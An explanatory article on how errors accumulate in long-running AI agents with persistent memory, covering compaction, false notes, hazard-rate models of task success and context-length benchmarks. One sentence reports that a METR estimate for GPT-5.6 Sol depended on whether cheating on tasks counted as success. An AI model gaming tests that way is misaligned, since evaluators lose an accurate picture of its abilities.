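# Slowly accumulating errors in long-running AI agents with persistent memory

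## How a long-running agent stores its instructions, notes and work

An AI agent is a large language model (LLM) that runs in a loop and uses tools to read and change things outside itself, such as files, databases and email accounts. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* (2025) defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop".

Most agents have so far worked on one task, returned an answer and started the next task with no memory of the last. Some now stay in service for weeks or months. A coding agent follows a project's conventions from one week to the next, and a support agent follows a customer's case across many sessions. Such an agent has to rely on records of its earlier work, including any mistakes in them. If it writes a wrong figure in its notes on Monday, it can treat that figure as an established fact on Friday, put it in a report and base further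 notes on it, while each day's output looks normal. Attackers sometimes plant false records, but ordinary work also produces them by accident.

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) calls an agent "always-on" if its behaviour depends on state that it accumulated before the current prompt or task. An agent that wakes once a day and reads yesterday's notes meets this definition. Running continuously is not enough if the agent wipes its state between requests, and neither is writing notes that it never reads, since unread notes cannot affect what it does later.

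### Four places where state lives

One example is an agent that keeps the books for a small furniture firm. It enters invoices, prepares payments for the owner to approve and writes a report every Friday. It stores its state in four places.

| Place | What the bookkeeping agent has there | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Context window | Instructions, the invoice now open, the results of recent look-ups | Until compaction, or the end of the session |
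| Compacted summary | A page or two on the morning's work | Until the next compaction rewrites it, or the session ends |
| Persistent memory | Notes on suppliers, a list of open items | Until somebody or something edits or deletes it |
| Outside work | The ledger, the Friday reports, payments | Independently of the agent |

The context window is the text that a model can take into account at one moment, measured in tokens, which are pieces of words. The model's only other source of information is what training fixed in its weights. The software around the model, called its harness, controls what goes into the window, runs the tools and manages the memory. Windows have grown large. *Context engineering* (Isabella He, 2026), a guide for developers who use Anthropic's models, lists one million tokens for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 200,000 for earlier models. But windows fill up quickly, because every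 document the agent opens stays there unless the harness removes it.

Compaction replaces the older parts of the context with a short summary so that the agent can keep working. The summary is still inside the context window, but it should have its own entry in the table because it is new text that the model wrote about the older text.

Persistent memory is text or data that the agent stores outside the context window and reads again in later sessions. It may be a folder of plain text files or a database.

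The outside work is what the agent was deployed to produce or maintain. Ding and colleagues do not count payments, sent messages and similar effects as memory, but insist that they remain traceable to the records that led to them. Many of these effects cannot be literally undone. A payment to the wrong supplier, for example, is harder to correct than a note, which the owner can delete.

### One working day

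When a session starts, the context window is empty. The harness first loads the standing instructions, which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, copies in from a file. The agent's notes come next. Anthropic's memory tool for developers adds an instruction that the model should view its memory directory before doing anything else. The documentation of OpenClaw, a personal assistant agent, describes a daily log and an optional file for decisions, preferences and lasting facts. The agent reads today's and yesterday's log pages at the start of a session, so a remark from before yesterday reaches the session only if it was also saved in the lasting file or if the agent looks for it.

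The agent then works in a loop: the model requests an invoice, the harness opens it and appends the text to the window, and the model produces its next request from the longer text. The agent works from file names and saved queries and opens documents when it needs them, rather than loading the firm's whole archive. Anthropic calls this approach "just in time". To save room, the harness can also clear old tool results, leaving a placeholder and the record of the call. This loses little as long as the agent can fetch the document again.

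With Anthropic's memory tool, the model chooses which notes to save and when, and the developer supplies the storage. Isabella He's sample storage code saves whatever text the model sends, without checking a new note against the invoice or bank statement it is based on.

Around noon the window reaches a set threshold and compaction starts. The harness gives the transcript to a model and requests a summary. Anthropic's default request is for "anything that would be helpful, including the state, next steps, learnings". The harness then drops everything before the summary, and the agent continues from the summary. In a worked example by Isabella He, a research agent had read eight documents of about 41,000 tokens each when compaction replaced them with a summary of about 2,800 tokens. The summary kept the main facts and a list of finished steps but dropped figures from the documents' appendix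 tables. Each compaction covers the whole transcript, including earlier summaries, so a fact from the morning may be rewritten several times by evening. So may an instruction that the owner typed into the chat at nine and nobody saved to a file. OpenClaw tries to limit the loss by prompting the model, shortly before compaction, to write down what it should keep.

When the session ends, the context window and the summary disappear, and the next session starts from the notes and the work saved outside the window. Developers sometimes force this break mid-task. In a later post on harness design, Anthropic contrasts compaction, where the same agent continues with a shortened history, with a context reset, where a fresh agent starts from a hand-off file. The reset gives a clean window, but the file must hold enough information for the new agent to continue the task. For coding, AI Engineer (2026),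 a conference organiser, describes a harness whose files include a feature list, a progress file, a code repository and markers for whether each feature passes its tests. If a marker wrongly shows that a broken feature passes, the next session may not fix it.

A second example from Isabella He shows how much a later session can depend on the notes. In one session an agent read reviews of four laboratory organisms and saved a file of comparative notes. A later session had to compare eight organisms, so it used the notes for those four and read reviews only for the other four. This halved the reading, but the agent didn't recheck the original four reviews, so any error in the notes about them would have carried over into the comparison.

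### Write, store, retrieve, use

Memory systems differ a good deal, but nearly all follow the same steps. The agent or its harness writes something down. The system stores it, perhaps after sorting, linking or shortening it. Later, a search or a fixed rule copies part of the store into the context window, and the model uses it when choosing its next action.

Errors can enter at any stage. A note can be wrong when the agent writes it. A correct note can lose its date or source in storage. Retrieval can miss the relevant note or return an outdated one. Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Storage to Experience* that outdated knowledge often fails without any visible sign, because it remains relevant to the question after it has stopped being true. The model can also mistake a tentative note for a settled one.

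Ding and colleagues propose adding a step between writing and storing, in which the system checks a record before anything relies on it. They call this "the missing gate". Of the 435 works in their survey, 269 deal with retrieval and 87 with such checks, most of them only implicitly. These are rough counts from a selected set of papers, but the gap is wide even though the team searched harder for work on control and repair than for work on recall.

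The path from writing to use also explains how an agent can behave differently in week six than on day one although nobody has retrained the model. Luo and colleagues write the agent's choice of action at time *t* as

$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(a_t \mid \mathcal{I}, o_t, m_t), \qquad m_t = \mathrm{Retrieve}(\mathcal{M}, o_t).$$

Here θ stands for the model's weights, 𝓘 for its fixed instructions, *o* for what it observes now, 𝓜 for the whole memory store and *m* for the part of the store that retrieval brings into the window. The symbol ~ means that the model draws the action from a probability distribution, so identical inputs can lead to different actions. Over six weeks, θ and 𝓘 can stay the same while 𝓜 grows by hundreds of notes, so the same invoice now brings up a different *m*, which changes the odds of each action. The observations change too, since the ledger that the agent opens in week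 six is largely its own work. In a few research systems θ also changes, because they write new experience into small sets of additional weights.

### Kinds of memory

The simplest memory is a raw log. The system stores a nearly unedited record of the agent's actions and observations on each task, called a trajectory, and searches these records when needed. It can search by date, keyword or similarity of meaning. To search by meaning, it converts each passage into a list of numbers and looks for passages with similar lists. A raw log contains the agent's mistakes, but also the evidence needed to identify them later, such as a bank's actual reply.

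Self-managed notes are shorter and more selective. The agent chooses what to write in its files and later edits or deletes it. Anthropic's memory tool and OpenClaw's files both work this way. The quality of these notes depends on the model's judgment in the middle of a task, before it is clear which details will matter in a month.

Other systems have a model rewrite what they store. The model may save a corrected or critical version of one finished trajectory, or it may consolidate several trajectories or notes, turning them into a shorter general lesson. For the bookkeeping agent, records of twenty payments might become "timber suppliers accept payment within 45 days". Luo and colleagues say consolidation aims to produce rules far shorter than the trajectories behind them. However, the lesson no longer shows which payments it came from, or whether any of them were exceptions.

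Of the ways to store an agent's past, extracting facts breaks it into the smallest pieces. Software extracts single statements, such as "Halden Timber's terms are 30 days", from conversations and documents and merges them with those already stored. Ding and colleagues report that some systems also record the period for which a fact held, so that new terms do not simply erase the old ones. A fact stored without a date or source is easy to retrieve but hard to question.

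Real agents mix these kinds. OpenClaw's daily log is close to a raw record, while its lasting file is a set of self-managed notes.

### A supplier marked as paid

Suppose the bookkeeping agent prepares a payment of €4,200 to Halden Timber on a Monday. The bank replies, "scheduled, awaiting approval". The agent writes in its notes, "Halden invoice paid." The owner is travelling and never approves the payment.

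On Friday a new session compiles the report. It searches memory for unpaid bills, finds Monday's note, and leaves Halden off the list of debts. The following week the agent tidies its supplier notes and adds, "Halden account clear, see Friday report." Comparing the two notes and the report would reveal no contradiction, because all three derive from a single misreading, with no independent confirmation from the bank. It would help to store each claim's provenance, a record of where it came from, when, and what it was derived from. If the bank's reply were attached to Monday's note, anyone who read it would see the mistake.

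Four different faults could leave Halden off that list, and they call for different repairs.

In the story, the agent has a false memory, meaning that a stored statement is wrong but the agent uses it correctly. Correcting Monday's note is necessary but not enough, because the later note and the report repeat the same claim. Ding and colleagues find that after correcting a record, memory systems rarely recheck what they derived from it.

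Suppose instead that the owner had said on the first day, "Never treat a bill as paid until it shows on the bank statement," and that compaction omitted this sentence from a summary, making it a lost instruction. Even if every note about Halden were accurate at that point, the agent would still make mistakes with Halden and other suppliers until someone restored the rule.

If the agent acts on its note and closes the Halden invoice in the ledger, the problem gets worse because the work it maintains is now damaged too. Wiping the agent's memory would not help, since the agent would open the ledger in its next session and find the invoice closed. Somebody has to repair the ledger, and the firm may not learn of the problem until Halden stops delivering timber.

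The last possibility is that the bank statement and the owner's instruction are both accurate and in the context window, but the model overlooks the line that matters among 300,000 tokens of invoices. Anthropic says this happens partly because models relate every token to every other, so *n* tokens give *n*² pairs to keep track of, and because they are trained on more short texts than long ones. A fresh session with only the statement and the instruction might well get the answer right. The error would then disappear with the crowded window, unless the agent had already saved its wrong conclusion as a false memory.

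You can't tell from the report alone which of the four has happened. To find out, someone has to compare the notes with the bank statement, see whether the rule is still in the context window, check the ledger, and rerun the question in a clean session.

### A long task and a long deployment

"Long-running" covers two situations. *Agents in the Large* (Dou, Jia and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a long-horizon task, which pursues one objective and ends when that objective is settled, from a long-lived setting, in which many tasks share documents, decisions, rules and procedures.

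The bookkeeping agent might spend thirty hours and go through a dozen compactions reconstructing a year's accounts from boxes of receipts, but this is still one task, and an accountant can examine the finished accounts as a whole. A year of weekly bookkeeping may contain no task longer than twenty minutes, yet each task starts from what the earlier ones left behind. The agent can finish every task to the owner's satisfaction and still leave something in the notes or the ledger that spoils a later one. Dou and colleagues distinguish ordinary tasks from maintenance of the shared setting by their purpose. Preparing one report is an ordinary task, whereas correcting a preference that will govern all future reports is maintenance. A single request from the owner can include both.

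The signs of trouble in a long deployment are also scattered. Dou and colleagues observe that only repeated failures across tasks, not a single failed action, show that a procedure is out of date. An agent that looks only at its current task has no opportunity to connect those failures, and neither does an owner who reads one report a week.

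## Theory: when small errors die out and when they compound

The simplest theory of long work treats every step as a separate chance to fail. If an agent errs with probability *p* at each step, and no step affects the next, its chance of a clean run of *n* steps is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

With *p* at 1%, the agent gets through 10 steps without an error 90% of the time, 100 steps 37% of the time, and 500 steps less than 1% of the time. With *p* at 0.1%, it gets through 1,000 steps without an error 37% of the time. If the bookkeeping agent takes 1,000 steps in a week, it needs *p* below about 0.07% to have a better than 50% chance of finishing the week without an error.

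### Half-lives and time horizons

The same reasoning works with time in place of steps. The hazard rate is the chance of a first failure in the next minute, given none so far. If it stays constant, the chance of getting through a task of length *t* is

$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}},$$

where $T_{50}$ is a half-life, the task length at which half of all attempts fail. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, argued that this describes AI agents fairly well, provided that *t* counts the minutes a human would need for the task and not the minutes the agent runs. Doubling the length of a task then squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. High reliability is expensive on this account: the agent reaches 80% success only on tasks about a third as long as its half-life,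 90% on tasks a seventh as long, and 99% on tasks a seventieth as long.

Ord's data came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR timed skilled people on software and research tasks, ran agents on the same tasks, and fitted a curve of each agent's success rate against the time people took. An agent's time horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which its curve crosses 50%. If the hazard is constant, the time horizon equals the half-life.

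Time horizons have grown quickly. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts GPT-5, from August 2025, at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours by March 2026. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra completes tasks that take a human about a work week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

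The trend in time horizons is more certain than any single estimate. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite to 228 tasks in January, 31 were eight hours or longer, and METR had timed humans on only five of those. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) finds that a plausible systematic error in the human times would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but would barely change the doubling time. METR's (2026) June estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026).

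METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Naam (2026) compares estimated task lengths on METR's scale with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about their internal work. At 80% success, the METR-based lengths are 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's.

### How well a constant hazard fits

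Ord's first test of the constant-hazard model was encouraging. The best model METR had tested at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. A constant hazard predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, and METR's estimate was 15, which is close given the noise. Across models, the exponential curve fitted about as well as METR's own curve, with one parameter fewer. But the test is weak because METR's 80% and 50% horizons come from the same two-parameter curve and so, as METR (2026) points out, are not fully independent.

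Repeated runs of the same task look much less like radioactive decay. METR usually runs each task six times. On tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every task were a coin toss, all six runs would agree on only about 3% of them. GPT-5's 50% success rate on two-hour tasks therefore depends largely on which tasks it can do, and only partly on luck during a run.

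In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the constant hazard. The new evidence was a set of fits of the Weibull curve,

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/s)^k},$$

in which *s* sets the time scale and *k* the direction of the hazard. With *k* = 1 the hazard is constant, with *k* below 1 it falls as the task goes on, and with *k* above 1 it rises. The fits gave AI agents a *k* of about 0.6 and humans about 0.37. Taken at face value, an agent that has survived the first hours of a task becomes less likely to fail in the next one, which would be good news for long deployments.

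But the average hazard can fall across many tasks without falling within any of them. Suppose an agent fails at a constant rate of 20% per hour on half of its tasks and 2% per hour on the other half. The average failure rate in the first hour is 11%. After ten hours most of the hard tasks have failed, so nearly all the survivors are easy ones, and the average rate has dropped to about 4%. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves more generally that curves of the kind METR and Ord fit can never rule out a hazard that rises within each task, however good the data.

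Zhao then extracts more from the repeated runs. Compare two fresh runs of a one-hour task with a single run of a two-hour task. Under a constant hazard, both successes in the first case are exactly as likely as the one success in the second, since each involves two hours of exposure. If the hazard rises during a task, the second hour of a long run is more dangerous than a fresh start, so the two short runs are the safer bet. In Zhao's model the chance that two runs of a task of length *t* both succeed is

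$$S(2^{1/k}\,t),$$

so the gap between the two curves gives *k*.

This method finds no clearly falling hazard for any model in METR's data. For the five strongest models in METR's original data release, all from 2025, it suggests a rising hazard. Results from the newer release are less clear. Three of the five models that Zhao could test in the same way show a rise, but the effect disappears for all ten leading models when Zhao keeps only tasks with measured human times. The method also assumes that runs of a task are independent of each other and that a long task is like a short one continued, which nobody can check with these data. If long tasks are harder per minute, the same pattern appears even when errors don't compound. Separating the two explanations would require running the same task at several lengths.

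Lower success on longer tasks can also be explained without accumulating errors. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* treats a task as an opponent with a skill rating, as in chess, and uses the task's duration to measure that rating. In the simplest version, an agent with a 50% horizon of *h* succeeds on a task of length *t* with probability *h*/(*h* + *t*). Its 80% horizon is then a quarter of its 50% horizon, which is almost exactly the ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. However, the time a task takes humans is an uneven measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, find that difficulty for AI hardly increases between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, then climbs steadily.

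A constant hazard therefore approximates success rates reasonably well near 50% but poorly far from it. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, it implies 99% success on tasks of up to about 35 minutes, while a Weibull curve with *k* = 0.6 implies about 2 minutes. Ord calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain", but a firm that wants reliable books needs a success rate of roughly 99%.

### When errors stay behind

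All these models describe the first failure in a task that starts without errors. METR says that a thousand separate one-hour problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times, not a thousand-hour task. But the tasks in a year of bookkeeping share one set of records. The important quantity is therefore the number of errors in the books at any time, which depends on what happens to an error after the agent makes it.

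An error may be repaired if the owner notices a wrong figure, or if the agent rereads the bank's reply and corrects its note. A constant hazard fit the agents' results well, which Ord took as a sign that they were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. Humans succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. With a constant hazard, that implies about 6% success at twelve hours, but they still succeeded more than 20% of the time. They may have been catching their own errors, though a mixture of stronger and weaker people would produce the same curve.

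An error may also breed, as the false note about Halden did.

The following model puts the two processes together. It is an illustration with invented rates, not a fit to any real agent. Let *E*(*t*) be the average number of uncorrected errors in the notes, files and ledger on day *t*. Each day the agent makes *a* new errors from fresh causes, each existing error causes *b* more, and the agent or its owner repairs a share *r* of the existing ones:

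$$E(t+1) = (1 + b - r)\,E(t) + a.$$

To see where this leads, look for a level at which the count stops changing. Setting *E*(*t*+1) = *E*(*t*) = *E*\* gives

$$E^* = \frac{a}{r-b},$$

which is a positive number only if *r* is larger than *b*. Subtracting *E*\* from both sides of the first equation gives

$$E(t+1) - E^* = (1 + b - r)\,\bigl(E(t) - E^*\bigr).$$

If *r* exceeds *b*, the multiplier is below one and the count settles at *a*/(*r* − *b*). If *b* exceeds *r*, the multiplier is above one and the count grows exponentially. If they are equal, the count grows by *a* per day.

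Suppose two agents start with no errors in their records. Both make 0.2 new errors a day, or one every five days, and both have 10% of their existing errors repaired each day. They differ only in *b*, which is 0.02 for agent A and 0.12 for agent B.

| Day | Errors held by A (*b* = 0.02) | Errors held by B (*b* = 0.12) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| 7 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 14 | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| 30 | 2.3 | 8.1 |
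| 60 | 2.5 | 23 |

An error lasts ten days on average before somebody repairs it. In that time it causes 0.2 further errors in A's records and 1.2 in B's. As with an infection, the number grows when each error causes more than one new error, so errors die out in A's records and compound in B's.

After two days the agents are almost impossible to tell apart. If errors occur independently and at random, it would take nearly 8,000 two-day trials of each agent for the difference between their error counts to reach twice its standard error. In this example, a two-day test mostly measures *a*, which does not determine the outcome.

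Halving B's rate of new errors would look like a large improvement in any short test. B would have about 11 errors on day 60 instead of 23, but it would reach 23 less than four weeks later. Raising the daily repair share from 10% to 14% instead would help more, because B would then have 7 errors on day 60 and never more than 10.

### What the model leaves out

An error count gives a misspelt supplier name the same weight as a payment to the wrong account, so an agent that makes fewer errors can still cost more. Suppose that 99 errors in 100 cost €10 each and the other one costs €50,000. The average cost is then about €510, nearly all of it from the rare error, and someone who examined 50 errors would miss that kind of error about 60% of the time.

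*E*(*t*) is also an average over many possible histories. Even for agent B, if errors spread and get repaired independently of one another, about four in five eventually die out, along with all the later errors they caused. The average of 23 comes largely from the few that keep spreading. Two copies of B in two similar firms could therefore have very different books after sixty days, and an early error that happens to reach a much-used template matters more than dozens in old correspondence.

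The rates can change with the state of the records. The repair rate is the most likely to fall, because people have limited time. Suppose agent A's owner can correct at most 0.3 errors a day, or about two a week. While A has fewer than five errors, the count still returns to its usual level of 2.5. But if a bad week leaves more than five errors in the records, new and inherited errors together arrive faster than the owner can remove them, and the count grows from then on, even though *a* and *b* have not changed.

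Old errors may also be harder to repair than new ones, because records derived from an old error seem to confirm it, as in the Halden case. Errors can also produce new errors at an increasing rate if reading its own past mistakes makes a model more likely to make others.

The hazard can also fall. An agent that saves a correct checklist, or adds a test that catches a type of mistake it has made before, lowers its *a* and raises its *r*. Persistent memory exists for this purpose, and an agent with good notes may well be more reliable in its sixth week than on its first day.

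## Controlled tests of performance as the context grows

An agent may make new errors at a higher rate (*a* in the model above) as its context window fills, because language models often do worse on a question when more text surrounds it. Researchers can measure this effect without running an agent for weeks by giving a model the same question with different amounts of surrounding text.

Such a test starts with a problem that the model solves well when nothing else is in the context. Researchers then add text and vary one thing at a time, such as the length of the added text, its content (from blank space to entries that closely resemble the right one), or the position of the evidence within it. They can also vary how many words the question shares with the evidence. A question about "Halden's payment terms" shares words with the note that answers it, while "How long do we have to pay for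 the oak?" may share none.

### Early results

In the best-known test, a model must find one sentence, the "needle", in a long unrelated text, the "haystack". *Lost in the Middle* (2023) found that models used evidence least well when it was near the middle of the context. RULER (2024) added tasks that require combining several pieces of evidence. *Needle Threading* (2024) found that context length lowered scores much more than the position or number of needles did. NoLiMa (2025) showed that retrieval gets worse when the question and the needle have few words in common. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), which gave the problem a popular name, tested 18 models and found that they became less reliable as the input grew, even on simple tasks.

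### Why length might matter

One explanation is that attention gets spread too thin. For each token it processes, a model gives weights to the tokens before it, and these weights add up to one. Suppose that one token matters and scores *s* points higher than the *n* − 1 others, which all score the same. Its weight is then

$$w = \frac{e^{s}}{e^{s} + n - 1}.$$

With *s* = 8, the weight is 75% among 1,000 tokens and 3% among 100,000. Raising the score by 4.6, the natural logarithm of 100, would bring it back to 75%. Longer texts therefore dilute attention only if the model has not learned to score relevant tokens further above irrelevant ones. Real models combine many such calculations in many layers, so the formula shows how dilution could happen but not how large it is.

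Similar items can reduce the weight an entry gets even when the text is short. If forty other suppliers' terms score exactly as high as Halden's, Halden's entry gets at most 1/41 of the weight.

Position may matter by itself, as the early results suggest. The shortage of long texts in training may also matter, because it leaves models with little training in relating tokens tens of thousands of positions apart.

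### Length without a failure to find the evidence

Any of these mechanisms could keep a model from finding the evidence. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) tests whether length also hurts a model that has found it. The team used school mathematics, multiple-choice questions, programming tasks, and a simple exercise in adding up three of fifty listed variables. They put the evidence at the beginning of the input and the question at the end, with essays by Paul Graham in between. In separate runs, they asked the model to recite the evidence and the question word for word, and counted any deviation as a failure.

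When essays lengthened the input to 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, about as many as without the essays, but its accuracy in answering them fell by 24.2%. On the sums, an input of 7,000 tokens lowered its accuracy from 96% to 37%, while its recitation score fell by only 8 points.

The team then removed possible causes one by one. When they replaced the essays with 30,000 blank spaces, Llama still lost 48 points on the sums. When they moved the evidence right next to the question and put the blanks before both, losses reached 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral 7B, another small model. Finally, they masked the added tokens so the models could not attend to them and the tokens only took up positions. With 30,000 masked tokens, Llama lost 50 points on the sums and Mistral lost 34.

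When the added text is masked, the model cannot attend to it, which rules out diluted attention and competition from similar items. The evidence is still far from the question, which suggests that training on shorter texts is a cause. But distance cannot explain the losses when the evidence was right next to the question. In that version the model could still attend to the blank spaces, so diluted attention may have contributed. More than one mechanism is probably involved. Masking may also exaggerate the effect, since such gaps are rare in training. Llama's programming score fell 50 points with masking and 19 with blank spaces.

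Long inputs hurt the larger models less. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 got every sum right with up to 30,000 blank spaces. On mathematics, GPT-4o lost 7 points and Gemini gained 6. The results for Claude are hard to use because the paper prints identical rows for it on two tasks. Du and colleagues did not test recitation on these commercial models, which sometimes refused to recite, so the finding about perfect retrieval comes only from Llama and Mistral. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) repeated the design in a pilot with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, using number-free prose in place of the essays. The rate of arithmetic failures stayed within four points as the input grew from about 100 to 63,000 tokens, so long inputs evidently do not hurt every model on every task.

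Training on longer texts, a seemingly obvious remedy, has drawbacks. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) compared shorter- and longer-context versions of two open model families, Phi-3 and OLMo 3. The longer-context versions did significantly worse in 20 of 23 comparisons.

Du and colleagues had more success by having the model first recite the relevant evidence, then solve the problem from a new, short prompt containing only the recitation and the question. With about 26,000 tokens of essays in the original context, this raised Mistral's accuracy on mathematics from 35.5% to 66.7%. GPT-4o, which was already strong on RULER, gained at most about 4 points there. The procedure works only if the model can find the evidence.

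### Facts scattered through a novel

The evidence an agent needs is rarely all in one block at the start of its context. *Not All Needles Are Found* (Ebrahimzadeh and Salili, 2026) tested each of four models on Balzac's *La Comédie humaine*, shortened to ten different lengths, with invented facts about its characters inserted at ten different positions. No model could know these facts from training. The questions tested whether a model could repeat a fact, draw a conclusion from the facts, and recognise that the text did not contain an answer. Each model answered every set of questions once with an ordinary prompt and once with a prompt that added "Don't make it up" and told the model to report missing information as missing.

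| Model | Full window (tokens) | Facts repeated correctly | Correct conclusions | Facts repeated correctly with "Don't make it up" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,000,000 | 99% | 98% | 97% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 128,000 | 99% | 92% | 97% |
| ChatGPT-5-mini | 272,000 | 89% | 88% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 175,000 | 68% | 48% | 67% |

All scores in the table are for a full context window. Gemini did best despite having by far the longest text, so the number of tokens alone poorly predicts performance. The position of the facts in the text also affected the models differently. Claude Haiku 4.5 drew correct conclusions only about half the time when the facts were in the middle, while Gemini and DeepSeek repeated facts almost perfectly from any position.

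The warning against inventing answers led ChatGPT-5-mini to make up fewer of them, but also to report facts as missing when they were in the text. A bookkeeping agent with this weakness could tell the owner that there is no record of a payment when the record is in its context window.

In another test, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili filled each window completely and scattered ten facts in nine different patterns. ChatGPT-5-mini repeated all ten when they lay mostly near the two ends and none when they clustered in the middle. The researchers call this "Distributional Collapse" and argue that it is a separate problem from position, partly because Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned badly even from facts near the ends. The evidence for this is weak. Their significance test treats the ten answers as independent, but all ten came from a single response to a single prompt, so one bad response could produce the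 whole result. Unlike Du and colleagues, they also did not check whether a model that drew a wrong conclusion had found the facts it needed.

### The same task in pieces

An agent's context also contains its own earlier answers, which can hurt its performance even when the context is short. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split 600 complete instructions into pieces. The instructions covered six kinds of task, such as writing code, querying a database and solving word problems. In one condition, the model received the whole instruction at once. In another, a second model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. The team ran each instruction in each condition ten times with each of 15 models, producing more than 200,000 conversations in total.

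Scores fell by 39% on average when the instruction came in pieces over several messages. GPT-4.1 wrote correct database queries 93% of the time when given the whole request at once and 46% of the time when given the pieces. Models kept 95% of their original performance when they received all the pieces as a list in one message, so splitting the instruction caused little of the drop. In a smaller experiment with two models, performance already dropped when the instruction came in just two pieces, so the length of the conversation was not the main cause either.

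Laban and colleagues divide the loss into a drop in aptitude and a rise in unreliability. Aptitude is the 90th percentile of a model's scores over its ten runs on an instruction, and unreliability is the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. A model has lost aptitude if every run drops from 90 to 60, but it has mainly become less reliable if some runs still reach 90 while others fall to 20. Aptitude fell by 16%, and unreliability rose by 112% to about 50 points.

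The scoring exaggerates this contrast somewhat. Four of the six tasks have only right and wrong answers, and a model gets full aptitude on those if it succeeds in just two of ten runs. A model that went from always right to right half the time would therefore show no loss of aptitude. Even so, the models could still solve most of the tasks on some attempts. Removing most of the randomness from the models' choice of words did not make them consistent. At the lowest randomness setting, GPT-4o's unreliability was about 3 points when it received whole instructions but still about 30 when it received them in pieces.

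According to Laban and colleagues, models tend to guess at missing details, offer a full solution too early and keep relying on it after new information contradicts it. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue instead that the models remain capable but misread what the user wants, and report a method that considerably reduces the performance loss.

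Misread intent can hardly be the whole explanation, though. In one of Laban and colleagues' variants, the user repeated every piece of the instructions in a final message. This raised GPT-4o's score on four of the tasks from 59.1% to 76.6%, but it scored 90.9% when it received the same list with no earlier conversation. The last message contained everything the model needed in both cases, so the 14-point difference must come from the earlier conversation, which included the model's own wrong answers.

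### Leading models in 2026

The best models have become much better at finding things in long texts. A demanding test called MRCR fills a long conversation with near-identical requests and asks the model to reproduce the reply to one of them, such as the fifth of eight. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% on the eight-request version at one million tokens in March 2026. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of that model, reports a score of 96.3% at comparable lengths.

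GraphWalks, which tests more than the ability to find information, fills the context with a list of connections between points. In its "BFS" tasks, the model has to follow these connections outwards from a starting point, step by step. In its "Parents" tasks, it only has to identify the points that lead directly to a given one. The GraphWalks scores below come from Agentpedia, a secondary site that attributes them to Anthropic's system card.

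| Test | Model | Shorter context | Longer context |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRCR, eight requests | GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% (256,000–512,000 tokens) | 73.8% (512,000–1 million) |
| MRCR, eight requests | GPT-6 Astra | 100% (256,000–512,000) | 96.3% (512,000–1 million) |
| GraphWalks BFS | Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.9 (256,000) | 68.1 (1 million) |
| GraphWalks BFS | Claude Mythos 5 | 91.1 (256,000) | 79.4 (1 million) |

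The newer models' scores drop less as the context grows, but Mythos 5 still does worse at following a chain of connections than at looking up a direct one. At one million tokens, it scored 79.4 on the BFS tasks and 97.5 on the Parents tasks.

*LEAPS* (2026), a benchmark from October, supports this. It tested 30 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on inputs of 8,000 to 512,000 tokens. As inputs grew longer, performance fell significantly on state tracking (following something that changes through the text) and on learning patterns from the text. Some models that performed similarly on recall tests differed on these tasks. Models also often did worse after the later training meant to improve their reasoning than before it. For a bookkeeping agent, working out a balance after 400 entries is closer to state tracking than to finding one passage in a long text.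 *LEAPS* did not include GPT-6 Astra, so it doesn't show whether Astra's gains on MRCR extend to such work.

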